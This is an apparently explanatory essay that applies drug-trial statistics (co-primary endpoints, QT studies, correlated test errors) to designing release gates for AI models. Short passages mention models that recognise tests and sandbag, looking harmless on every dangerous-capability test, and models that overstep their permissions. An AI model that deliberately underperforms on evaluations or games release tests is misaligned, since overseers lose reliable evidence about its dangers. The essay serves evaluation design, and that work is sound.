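With three endpoints at a correlation of 0.2, a drug that works on all of them has only a 55% chance of passing all three. A company that needed 100 patients per group for one endpoint would need 146 for all three. Offen and colleagues give the chance of passing nine independent endpoints as 14%, but 0.8⁹ is 13.4%. The increases of 58% and 48% for four endpoints come from recalculating with the formula above.

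Restoring the lost power takes fewer extra patients than the size of the loss might suggest. Requiring success on nine independent endpoints cuts a trial's power to a sixth of its original value, but a trial about twice as large restores it, because even a modest increase in size makes failure on each endpoint much rarer.

Drug companies paid for this work and employed the people who did it. This is a reason for more caution about the team's recommendations, most of which would make approval easier, but it does not affect the arithmetic. The FDA gives the same 64% for two independent endpoints. It advises designing a trial with about 90% power on each of two endpoints, for a joint power of 81%, and thinking carefully before using more than two. Offen and colleagues reply that a company relying on a single large trial would usually want at least 90% power overall, so it still has to pay for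 extra patients.

### Fewer endpoints, or graded claims

Offen and colleagues' first recommendation was to find a single primary endpoint. Migraine patients ranked pain relief above relief from other symptoms, so the team suggests making pain the primary endpoint and requiring only a "trend" on the rest, perhaps by testing them at the 5% significance level instead of 2.5%. With two independent endpoints, this raises the joint power from 64% to 70%. The FDA later moved partway toward a single primary endpoint by reducing its migraine endpoints from four to two.

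The objection is that an endpoint may be on the list to guard against a misleading result on another. In trials for an enlarged prostate, regulators wanted an improvement in urine flow as well as in symptoms. A sleeping pill would improve the symptom score without treating the prostate, because patients would get up less often at night. Offen and colleagues accept this reason but argue that companies need not repeat the check in every trial once researchers understand how a class of drugs works.

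AI developers have similar checks, such as testing whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Dropping this test would make good results on every other test harder to trust, even though it does not measure a harm itself. Dropping a check after enough experience is also harder to justify for AI, because a new model may behave differently from the last one.

Another suggestion, from a workshop with the FDA in 2004, was to prove some endpoints in a mid-stage trial and leave fewer for the final one. This works for a drug because the molecule stays the same between trials, but an AI model changes during training, so one that passes a test halfway through may not pass it at the end.

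Regulators can also keep every endpoint but allow a narrower claim for a drug that succeeds on only some of them. Offen and colleagues welcomed the FDA's willingness to do this for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain disorder. A drug that relieved only the pain could be approved for that pain, and one that also improved other features could be approved for fibromyalgia itself. In *Changes are still needed on multiple co-primary endpoints*, Chuang-Stein and Li (2017) argue for tiered claims like these when endpoints are equally important and mostly unrelated.

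The AI counterpart is a limited release. A developer whose model fails only the cyberattack criterion might give it to vetted security teams only. But the comparison holds only if the restriction removes the danger. A drug that relieves a patient's pain does no harm by failing to relieve their fatigue, but a model that fails its test for unauthorised action may be as dangerous with a hundred users as with a million.

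### Composites

A composite combines several outcomes into one, so a trial needs only one test. Heart trials often count the first heart attack, stroke or death as a single event, which gives researchers more events to analyse. The FDA accepts such composites but warns that they can mislead when the components differ in importance. The overall result could look favourable, for example, if a drug prevented many minor events but caused a few more deaths. The FDA therefore expects companies to report every component separately, though a trial sized for the composite will often be too small to establish the drug's effect on any one of them.

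Using an average is even riskier. Suppose a drug trial has four independent endpoints, with 80% power on each, and the researchers test the average of the four results. A drug that works on three endpoints and does nothing on the fourth passes 98.7% of the time. A drug that harms patients on the fourth endpoint as much as it helps them on each of the others passes 80% of the time.

A developer would run the same risk if it pooled its safety tests. Suppose it has five criteria, tests each on the same number of tasks, and requires an overall failure rate below 1%. A model that oversteps its permissions in 4% of tasks and fails each of the other four criteria in 0.1% has an overall failure rate of 0.88%. With enough tasks, the developer would be almost certain to release the model, even though its failure rate on one criterion is four times the 1% margin.

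As a compromise, a developer could make the criteria for catastrophic harms mandatory and allow some failures among the lesser ones. Rheumatologists use a similar rule. Under the American College of Rheumatology's scoring system, a patient counts as having responded if two specific features of the disease improve and at least three of five others do too. If seven independent tests each have 90% power, a good model passes all seven 48% of the time, but it passes two mandatory tests and at least three of the other five 80% of the time. In exchange, the developer has to accept that a model may be released even though it truly fails two of the lesser criteria.

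### Looser standards

The other remedies keep every endpoint and make each test easier to pass. Before the team's report, Offen had co-written one such proposal. Like the 15.8% level of Niehaus and colleagues, it considers only drugs that have no effect on any endpoint. The team preferred to also consider drugs that work on some endpoints but not others.

Of the team's own two methods, restricting the null hypothesis to plausible drugs barely helps in trials of ordinary size, so the real alternative is to control the average error. In the simplest version, a drug has either no effect or an unlimited effect on each of *k* endpoints. Leaving out the case where it works on all of them, there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to be unfit. If the endpoints are independent and the trial tests each at level *a*, the average error over these cases is

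((1 + *a*)ᵏ − 1) / (2ᵏ − 1).

Setting this equal to 2.5% gives levels within about a tenth of a percentage point of those Offen and colleagues list, which are 3.6% for two endpoints, 5.5% for three and 8.2% for four. For five endpoints it gives 12%, which they appear to list under nine. For nine it gives 34%.

The level rises because most of the drugs in the average fail on several endpoints. These drugs almost never pass, so they lower the average and allow a much higher error rate for drugs that fail on only one. A developer with a long list of criteria could therefore use this method to justify very weak tests.

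The FDA rejects any increase in the significance level for co-primary endpoints. The next table compares the remedies for four independent endpoints, assuming 80% power on each endpoint where the drug works. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, which is the factor by which a pass should improve the odds that the drug works on all four.

| Rule | Drug that works on all four passes | Drug that works on only three passes | Ratio |
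|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 2.5% | 41% | 1.3% | 32 |
| All four at 2.5%, with 62% more patients | 80% | 2.1% | 38 |
| All four at 8.2% (average error control) | 72% | 6.4% | 11 |
| Any three of the four at 2.5% | 82% | 52% | 1.6 |
| Only two endpoints, each at 2.5% | 64% | 64%, if the missing effect is on a dropped endpoint | 1 |
| Average of all four at 2.5% | Over 99% | 98.7% | 1.0 |

Only the larger trial improves joint power without making a pass weaker evidence. The average barely distinguishes good drugs from a drug that is missing an effect, although it looks excellent when judged only on the good drugs.

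### When outcomes are related

The later paper *Sample Size Estimation using a Latent Variable Model* (McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) looks more closely at correlation and develops a method for endpoints of different kinds, such as a continuous score combined with a yes-or-no outcome. In its example with four endpoints, a co-primary trial, which must succeed on all four, needed more patients than a trial of the weakest endpoint alone. A trial that could succeed on any one endpoint needed fewer than a trial of the strongest alone.

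*Impact of correlation structure on sample size requirements of statistical methods* (Fuyama, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025) compares co-primary endpoints with composites and with a method that ranks outcomes by priority. It uses results from a trial of the migraine drug zolmitriptan. After two hours, 41.5% of patients on the highest dose were free of pain, against 14.3% on placebo, and 68.3% were free of their most bothersome other symptom, against 42.9% on placebo.

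For 90% power, the co-primary design needed between 82 and 84 patients per group at every combination of correlations tested. A composite that counted patients free of both symptoms needed from 15 to more than 9,999. The composite's sample size varied so much because its result depends on whether the same patients lose both symptoms. Suppose half the patients in each group lose their pain and half lose their nausea. If these are the same patients in the drug group but different patients in the placebo group, then 50% of the drug group and none of the placebo group are free of both. The composite shows a large benefit, even though the drug did no better than placebo on either symptom. Fuyama and colleagues found in simulations that composites could show a benefit when neither outcome had improved.

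The prioritised method compares every patient on the drug with every patient on placebo. If only one of the two is free of pain, that patient wins. If they are tied on pain, the researchers compare them on the other symptom. The drug succeeds if its patients win significantly more often than they lose. This method needed only 19 to 65 patients per group.

The methods differed most when Fuyama and colleagues added side effects, which 42.5% of patients had on the drug and 18.1% had on placebo. The co-primary design, which now also required the drug to cause fewer side effects than placebo, failed even with 9,999 patients per group. No number would have been enough, because the drug caused more side effects. The prioritised method, with side effects ranked last, needed only 34 to 52 patients per group. Pain alone decides 44% of the comparisons, and side effects decide about 12% if the outcomes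 are unrelated.

Fuyama and colleagues present the three-outcome case only as an illustration, because nobody expects a drug to have fewer side effects than placebo. They conclude that co-primary endpoints are reliable for showing that a drug is better on everything but unsuitable for weighing benefits against harms. Weighing them makes sense for a migraine drug, because a patient may accept some dizziness to be rid of the pain. But a criterion on biological weapons is meant to stop a release whatever the model's other merits. A developer that ranked it below two other criteria would often reach a verdict before considering it.

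### The thorough QT study

The closest case in drug safety is the test for whether a drug disturbs heart rhythm. The QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover electrically, as measured on an electrocardiogram. Doctors correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc. A drug that lengthens the QT interval can cause torsades de pointes, a rhythm disturbance that may be fatal.

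In May 2005, the FDA adopted an international guideline under which most new drugs went through a "thorough QT study" in healthy volunteers. As *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) explains, the company had to rule out an average increase of 10 milliseconds in the heart's QT interval compared with placebo. An increase of that size is not dangerous in a healthy person, but it might be in a patient with heart disease or unusually high levels of the drug. The company could still seek approval for a drug that exceeded the limit, so a false rejection typically meant more testing, with closer heart monitoring in later trials.

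The original analysis required a drug to pass every test. *Midostaurin does not prolong cardiac repolarization defined in a thorough electrocardiogram trial* reports a study of a leukaemia drug that had to pass at nine time points, one before the day's dose and eight after it. At each, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect had to be below 10 milliseconds. By Offen and colleagues' figures, if each of nine tests has 80% power and the results have a correlation of 0.8, a harmless drug passes all nine only 58% of the time. That figure is too low if the drug's effect peaks at one time and is close to zero at the others, but companies still needed large studies to be confident that a harmless drug would pass.

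The midostaurin study also had a rule that could be met by passing any one of several tests. The researchers gave some volunteers moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval, and had to detect an increase of more than 5 milliseconds at one or more of five time points. Without this check, finding no increase with midostaurin might have meant only that the study could not detect one. AI developers need to check their benchmarks and red teams in the same way, using a model known to have the dangerous ability.

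In December 2015, the international body behind the guideline endorsed a different main analysis. Researchers fit a model to the measurements at all time points and doses, usually a straight line:

change in QTc = *a* + *b* × concentration of the drug in the blood.

They then test one number, the predicted change at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. Its upper bound must be below 10 milliseconds. This recovers power because one test replaces many and every measurement helps estimate the line.

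Ji and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 424 QT study reports from 2016 to 2024. The median study that used the new analysis was 67% smaller when each volunteer received only one treatment, and 35% smaller when each received every treatment in turn. These were different studies of different drugs, so the analysis may not account for the whole reduction. Some of the new studies are small enough to fail many harmless drugs. *No clinically relevant QTc prolongation with ceftibuten or ledaborbactam etzadroxil* describes studies of 36 and 47 people with estimated power of 72% and 82% respectively, although those estimates leave out the precision gained from the model.

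The new analysis can go wrong if its model does not fit the data. Among 70 drugs that lengthened the QT interval, the standard linear model was adequate for 60%. The drug macimorelin lengthened the interval some time after its concentration peaked, for unknown reasons. A model fitted to the single high dose in its thorough QT study would have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But in another study with three doses, an FDA reviewer found that the two lower doses had the same effect as the highest.

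AI developers could do something similar where several tests measure one danger under increasing pressure. For example, a developer that tests whether attackers can get past a safeguard in 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts could fit one curve to all the results and set the margin at the number of attempts it expects from a determined attacker. This would give the developer more power than requiring a separate pass at each level. The developer would still need some real data near that number, because an attacker might find a new method that the curve did not predict. No such curve connects biological weapons to unauthorised action, so this method can reduce the number of tests within a criterion but not the number of criteria.

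### Which AI tests can grow

In theory, larger tests are the best remedy, and they are often affordable for automated benchmarks. As a test grows, the developer has to allow a few failed tasks, or good models will fail the test more often. The table assumes five independent criteria, each with a 1% margin, and a good model that fails 1 task in 1,000 on each. In every row, a model exactly at the margin passes the test less than 5% of the time.

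| Tasks per criterion | Failures allowed | Good model passes one criterion | Good model passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 65% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 88% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 96% |

Roughly doubling the number of tasks quadruples the chance of releasing a good model, with the same protection against a model at the margin. But people need time to write new tasks that differ from the old ones in more than wording. A developer may also find it awkward to explain why it released a model that failed two safety tasks, even though the stricter-looking rule of no failures in 299 tasks gives no better protection.

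Trials with people are much harder to enlarge. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took 153 participants and eight weeks, and it covered only biology. A developer that ran three trials of that size on separate dangers would need about 50% more people in each to restore the joint power to that of a single trial. That is about 230 more people in total, each of whom might spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

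Expert red-teaming is expensive for a different reason, because a whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose, as before, that a team breaks a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. With one campaign on each of three criteria, an acceptable model passes all three 73% of the time. If the developer hires three independent teams per criterion and fails the model only when at least two succeed, that rises to 92%, and the chance that a model dangerous on one criterion passes that criterion falls from 10% to 2.8%. But this takes nine campaigns instead of three, and the developer must ignore a success by only one team, which would be reckless if that team had obtained working instructions for a weapon.

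A developer with a limited budget should therefore make its automated tests very powerful, so that they reject almost no good models, and spend the rest on the few human tests that limit the joint power. If four automated tests have 99% power each and one human trial has 80%, the joint power is 77%. Improving the automated tests further could raise it to at most 80%.

### What a false rejection costs

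Holding back a good drug can lead to deaths that few people notice, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Ji and colleagues mention a concern among scientists that the focus on the QT interval has led companies to abandon promising drugs. A failed late-stage trial can take years to repeat, and patients with a serious disease may have no other treatment in the meantime.

A developer can usually correct a false rejection of an AI model faster. It can add safeguards or run a second test on new tasks, as long as it counts every attempt. Users can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. But models go out of date quickly. If a model would have been the developer's best for six months, a six-week delay takes away about a quarter of that time.

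Delay also deprives the public of some of the model's defensive uses. A model that is good at finding flaws in software could help defenders fix them before attackers find them. A limited release can preserve much of this benefit in this case, because fairly few organisations maintain the most widely used software. It helps less when millions of ordinary users have to defend themselves.

The most disputed drawback of holding back a model is that competitors may release theirs first. A drug regulator holds every company to the same standard, so a company that fails does not lose its market to an untested rival. An AI developer that holds back a model may lose users to a developer with weaker safeguards, which is part of Anthropic's case for not binding itself when competitors are not bound. But competitors gain just as much when a developer correctly holds back a dangerous model as when it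 wrongly holds back a safe one. Better tests would therefore not answer the argument. If it works at all, it supports a looser margin or common rules for all developers.

Clearing an unsafe AI model also differs from approving a bad drug. The drug mostly harms people who chose to take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Misuse of the model can harm people who never used it. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights have been published or stolen.

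How strong a pass has to be depends on how much worse a false clearance is than a false rejection. Suppose a candidate is as likely to be fit as unfit, and a false clearance is five times as bad, which might be reasonable for a drug against a fatal disease with no treatment. A pass then has to improve the odds that the candidate is fit more than fivefold. Even the relaxed 8.2% level is enough, because its ratio is 11. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad, as it might be for a model that could help someone make biological weapons, even four tests at the full 2.5% level are too weak, because their ratio is 32.

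In that second case, the developer needs both stricter tests and more power. By the same formulas, testing each of the four criteria at 0.5% with a joint power of 80% requires about 2.2 times the original sample and gives a ratio of 189. A developer can collect a sample that large for automated benchmarks. Where it can't, as in most trials on people, it has to accept more false rejections or find a different kind of evidence.

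## What happens when the tests err together

If the tests tend to fail the same good models, more good models pass all of them than if the errors were independent, as the figures on joint power in drug trials showed. But more bad models also pass if the tests tend to miss the same flaws, and the harm from those models is usually much larger than the gain from the extra good ones.

Suppose a developer has eight tests of one requirement, each of which passes 95% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones. If the tests' errors are independent, an acceptable model has a 66% chance of passing all eight, and an unacceptable one has a chance of about 1 in 15,000. If the tests always give the same result, those chances rise to 95% and 30%. The acceptable model's chance is then about 1.4 times as high, while the unacceptable model's is more than 4,500 times as high.

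Correlated errors are a problem for repeated tests of the same requirement, but the intersection-union bound holds for separate mandatory criteria however the tests' errors are related.

### Pollanen's model

Pollanen calculates results for cases between full independence and full agreement. In his model, every candidate is either acceptable or unacceptable, whatever the tests show. Each test has a miss rate, the chance that it passes an unacceptable candidate, and a false-alarm rate, the chance that it fails an acceptable one. His main examples use the same rates as above, 30% and 5%.

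To make the tests err together, he gives each candidate a hidden number *T*, drawn from a standard normal distribution, which affects all of its tests. For an unacceptable candidate, a high *T* means that its flaw hides well from this set of tests. For an acceptable one, it means that the tests recognise its quality easily. The score on each test combines *T* with random noise that belongs to that test alone, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores among candidates of the same class. A candidate then passes any one test with probability

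π(*T*) = Φ((*z* + √ρ *T*) / √(1 − ρ)).

As before, Φ is the normal distribution function. At these error rates, *z* is 1.64 for acceptable candidates and −0.52 for unacceptable ones. If the gate requires *r* passes out of *k* tests, then

P(clears the gate) = the average, over *T*, of P(at least *r* passes in *k* tries, each with chance π(*T*)).

When *r* equals *k*, this is the joint power formula from drug trials, applied to bad candidates as well as good ones.

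Because of the hidden number *T*, a small share of unacceptable candidates accounts for most of those that pass every test. At a correlation of 0.3, an unacceptable candidate with a *T* of 0, the average, passes each test 27% of the time and all eight about once in 40,000. About one unacceptable candidate in 44 has a *T* above 2. At exactly 2, it passes each test 75% of the time and all eight 10% of the time. An acceptable candidate with a *T* of −2 passes each test only 74% of the time, slightly less often than the unacceptable candidate with a *T* of 2. Adding more tests of this kind would never correct that ranking, because the unacceptable candidate would still be more likely to pass each one.

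The last step is precision, the share of cleared models that are in fact acceptable. If there are Ω unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, and the gate clears a share *q* of the unacceptable ones and σ of the acceptable ones, then

precision = 1 / (1 + Ω *q* / σ).

If there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, a precision of 99% requires good candidates to pass the gate at 9,900 times the rate of bad ones.

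### What 99% precision takes

The table gives Pollanen's results for that mix of candidates when a model has to pass every test.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed for 99% precision | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | just under 10% |

Pollanen proves that adding tests can bring precision as close to 100% as a developer likes, as long as the developer can keep finding tests with the same error rates and correlation. But the share of good models that pass every test falls towards zero, so a very long list of such tests is almost useless.

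Allowing some failures helps only if the correlation between the tests' errors is low. With 80 independent tests, a developer can require 41 passes and reach 99% precision while keeping practically every good model. At a correlation of 0.1, it must require 64 passes to reach that precision, and it keeps 99% of the good models. At 0.3, it must require all 80 and loses 72% of the good models. At 0.5, even requiring all 80 does not achieve 99% precision.

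Pollanen calculated these figures from assumed error rates and did not measure any developer's tests. He assumes that every pair of tests is equally correlated, but real tests probably come in clusters that share a data source or a method. Dependence between tests also does not always destroy information. If good models always passed both of two tests or neither, and bad models always passed exactly one, each test alone would be worthless, but together they would separate the two groups perfectly. Nothing suggests that safety tests behave this way.

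### Five hundred checkpoints

In Pollanen's worked example, a training run has produced 500 checkpoints, and experience suggests that 10 of them are acceptable. The developer has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes, without measuring, that their correlation is 0.2.

| Passes required | Precision at 0.2 | Expected false releases at 0.2 | Precision at 0.4 | Expected false releases at 0.4 |
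|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.94 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 4.3 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.79 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| 10 of 12 | 0.57 | 7.2 | 0.27 | 25.7 |

If the true correlation is 0.4, a rule requiring all 12 passes clears about seven good checkpoints and four bad ones, when the developer expected about six good ones and probably no bad ones. Misjudging the correlation lowers precision by 0.32, about twice as much as it would have if the rule allowed one failed test. The share of good checkpoints that pass rises from 62% to 69%, so a developer that looked only at its known good models would see an improvement.

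Twelve tests cannot meet the 99% target even at the assumed correlation. If candidates must still pass every test, the developer would need 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4. Precision is the chance that a candidate that passes every test is acceptable. That chance may be lower for the one the developer then chooses, for example if it picks the passing checkpoint with the best coding scores and better coders are more likely to have the hidden flaw.

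### The most lenient gate that meets the target

When both classes have the same correlation, each extra required pass raises precision, so a developer that cares only about precision will always require every pass. The gain in precision can be far too small to justify the loss of good models, as in the earlier case where requiring all 20 passes instead of 15 rejected most of them. Pollanen therefore recommends setting a target for precision and choosing the lowest number of passes that meets it. If no number does, the developer should admit that the target is out of reach rather than use the strictest gate as though it met the target.

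Pollanen warns that this rule is only for repeated tests of one requirement. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, four for each of five mandatory criteria, and approves any model that passes at least 15. At Pollanen's error rates, a model that is acceptable on four criteria but unacceptable on unauthorised action would be approved 93% of the time. If the developer also required it to pass all four tests of unauthorised action, it would be approved less than 1% of the time.

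### Certifying a gate from labelled models

A developer doesn't have to trust the hidden-factor model. Pollanen describes a way to certify a gate directly:

1. Collect models that are known to be acceptable or unacceptable and that resemble the future candidates.
2. Fix the tests, their pass marks and a shortlist of gates without looking at how these models do.
3. Run the models through the tests. For each gate, calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of unacceptable models it clears and a lower limit on the share of acceptable models it keeps.
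4. Put both limits into the precision formula, which gives a lower limit on precision, and choose the most lenient gate whose limit meets the target.

The developer divides its permitted error among all the limits, much as in a Bonferroni correction. With 20 gates and an overall error of 5%, each of the 40 limits may be wrong 0.125% of the time. All 40 are then correct at once at least 95% of the time, so the developer may choose among the gates after seeing the results.

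Suppose there are 100 bad candidates for every good one and the gate keeps at least 30% of good models. To reach 99% precision with this procedure, the developer would have to test about 221,000 unacceptable models and clear none of them. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so they don't automatically count as separate models. If good and bad candidates are equally common and 90% precision is enough, the same formula requires about 200 unacceptable models. A developer could make some of these on purpose, for example by training models to overstep their permissions, but planted flaws might be easier to detect than natural ones.

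### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have wrongly assumed independence before. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs them all, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

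Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more and compared their results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 cases. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight programs failed.

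The students had made similar mistakes. Several, for instance, checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart.

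The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own UCLA study, which found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided. Faults that look unrelated can still make two programs fail on the same input. They add that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

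The reply is convincing on this narrow point, since the critics had no test in which independence held. But all these experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also remark that people who write test cases are likely to share the programmers' misconceptions, which applies directly to safety tests.

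*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. The agents worked from the original specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same mistake of drawing the wrong kind of circle around three points.

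Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by correcting isolated mistakes, but it corrected almost none of the common ones. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in its group could outvote. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 cases on average, and no group failed on more than 419, so these groups must have been failing on nearly the same inputs.

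Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that a vote among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share dropped below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

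In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that life-critical systems need such high reliability that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent.

### Why AI safety tests share errors

Some shared causes make every test more lenient as well as raising the correlation between errors. This also weakens an all-must-pass rule across separate criteria. If a flaw in the common set-up lets each test pass 40% of unfit models instead of 5%, the intersection-union limit on false clearances rises from 5% to 40%.

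Weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do, is one such cause. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. It also reports that with a limit of 50 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 14 hours 80% of the time, up from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million.

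A developer that uses the same low limit for every test may therefore judge a model to be below its thresholds for both cyberattacks and AI research. The effect does not appear on every test, since every model AISI tried on a health benchmark stopped improving within the usual budget.

Many developers use one AI model to grade another's answers, and graders make similar mistakes even when they come from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI judges chose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. Ten of the judges came from five small models, each given two styles of prompt, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), they provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93%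 of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

These numbers can't be used directly in Pollanen's formulas. Hossain and colleagues correlated right-or-wrong verdicts across pairs of answers, whereas Pollanen's correlation is between underlying scores across models of the same true standing. Pollanen also warns that a single "effective number" of tests generally cannot describe both how many good models pass and how many bad ones do. Still, a correlation of 0.56 between judges from three rival companies suggests that a panel of graders may not correct its members' errors. Adding a different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and reports that the two kinds made correlated errors.

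Shared training data is one likely reason models make the same errors, though its effect is hard to isolate. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the wider study, models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but so did more accurate models, regardless of company or design. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as graders. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Judges sometimes overrated models from their own company by an especially large amount.

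When one team runs every test, a single error can spread through all the results. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) describes a marketing assistant that had to meet every criterion before release. Two of the criteria, success and helpfulness, ranked 38 test runs in exactly the same order because the same code detected the problems for both, so Maiorano merged them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, identifies a conflict of interest when a developer uses a model, or a close relative of it, to grade the safety of the model's own filtered versions.

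A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them could look harmless on every test of dangerous abilities at once. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this behaviour sandbagging.

Safeguards can share weaknesses in the same way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, and points out that layers that all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one. A developer that relies on refusal training, a classifier and monitoring should ask whether one trick defeats all three.

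### Making the tests less alike

In Pollanen's example of 12 tests, adding a different kind of test prevents many more false releases than adding a similar one. At a correlation of 0.4, a thirteenth test that shares the same hidden factor lowers the expected false releases from 4.3 to 3.8 and raises precision from 62% to 64%. A thirteenth test with the same error rates but unrelated errors lowers them to 1.3 and raises precision to 84%, though it also rejects about 5% of the good checkpoints that would otherwise have passed.

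Published scores are a poor guide to which tests have unrelated errors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three underlying abilities across 134 models, suggesting considerable overlap. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models differently, with correlations near or below zero. These benchmarks may simply measure different things under one name, so the weak correlations don't establish that their errors are independent. Both papers also combine good and bad models, so neither measures how often two tests miss the same flaw.

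Some changes are worth making even without that measurement. AISI recommends addressing weak elicitation by testing at several token budgets and checking whether performance has stopped rising. A single run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, but the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. A second team with its own tools, tasks and grader would remove errors that come from one team's methods. Gringras recommends testing in both multiple-choice and open-ended form to address errors that come from question format.

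Mixing graders helps to some extent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On a set of safety questions, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67% to 71%. On a general set, however, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone, so a more independent panel can still be less accurate.

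Tests are less likely to err together when some of them don't use an AI judge. In Maiorano's study, automatic checks caught slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which an AI judge could not detect from the text, and the judge caught poor content that the checks had missed. A similar approach to testing for biological weapons risk would combine a benchmark with expert red-teaming and a laboratory trial, because these share fewer weaknesses than three benchmarks would.

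A developer that keeps an AI grader should compare it with human judgements separately for each danger. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, tested how well GPT-4o could detect answers that their source documents did not support. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 overall, but between 0.62 and 0.88 depending on the subject. A cheaper grader scored only 0.60, although it followed the required output format perfectly. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 cases labelled by two people before a grader's scores may block a release in a new domain, and they recheck the grader whenever its underlying model changes. A hundred cases would show whether a grader is barely better than guessing, but not whether it misses one rare kind of dangerous answer.

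## How drug regulators and companies have fought over which endpoints count

The calculations so far take the list of criteria as given. Drug companies, regulators, doctors and patients have argued for decades over which endpoints belong on the list, because dropping one difficult endpoint can turn a failed drug into a successful one.

### Cognition and function in Alzheimer's disease

The FDA required drugs for Alzheimer's dementia to succeed on measures of both cognition and daily functioning. A company could replace the functioning scale with a "global" rating, a clinician's overall judgement of how the patient is doing.

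This rule works poorly for people in the early stages, who still manage daily life normally or nearly so. A drug can't improve functioning that hasn't yet declined, so a drug that would delay dementia by years could fail a trial of ordinary length. The agency has loosened the rule for these patients in three successive drafts.

In the first, the FDA's *Alzheimer's Disease* (2013), the agency kept both endpoints for dementia. For patients on the verge of dementia, it accepted a single scale that covers cognition and function together. Its example was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), on which a clinician scores six areas, from memory to personal care, for a total between 0 and 18. For patients with only subtle cognitive problems, the agency offered accelerated approval based on cognition alone. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early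 evidence that it is likely to help, but the company must confirm the benefit in later research.

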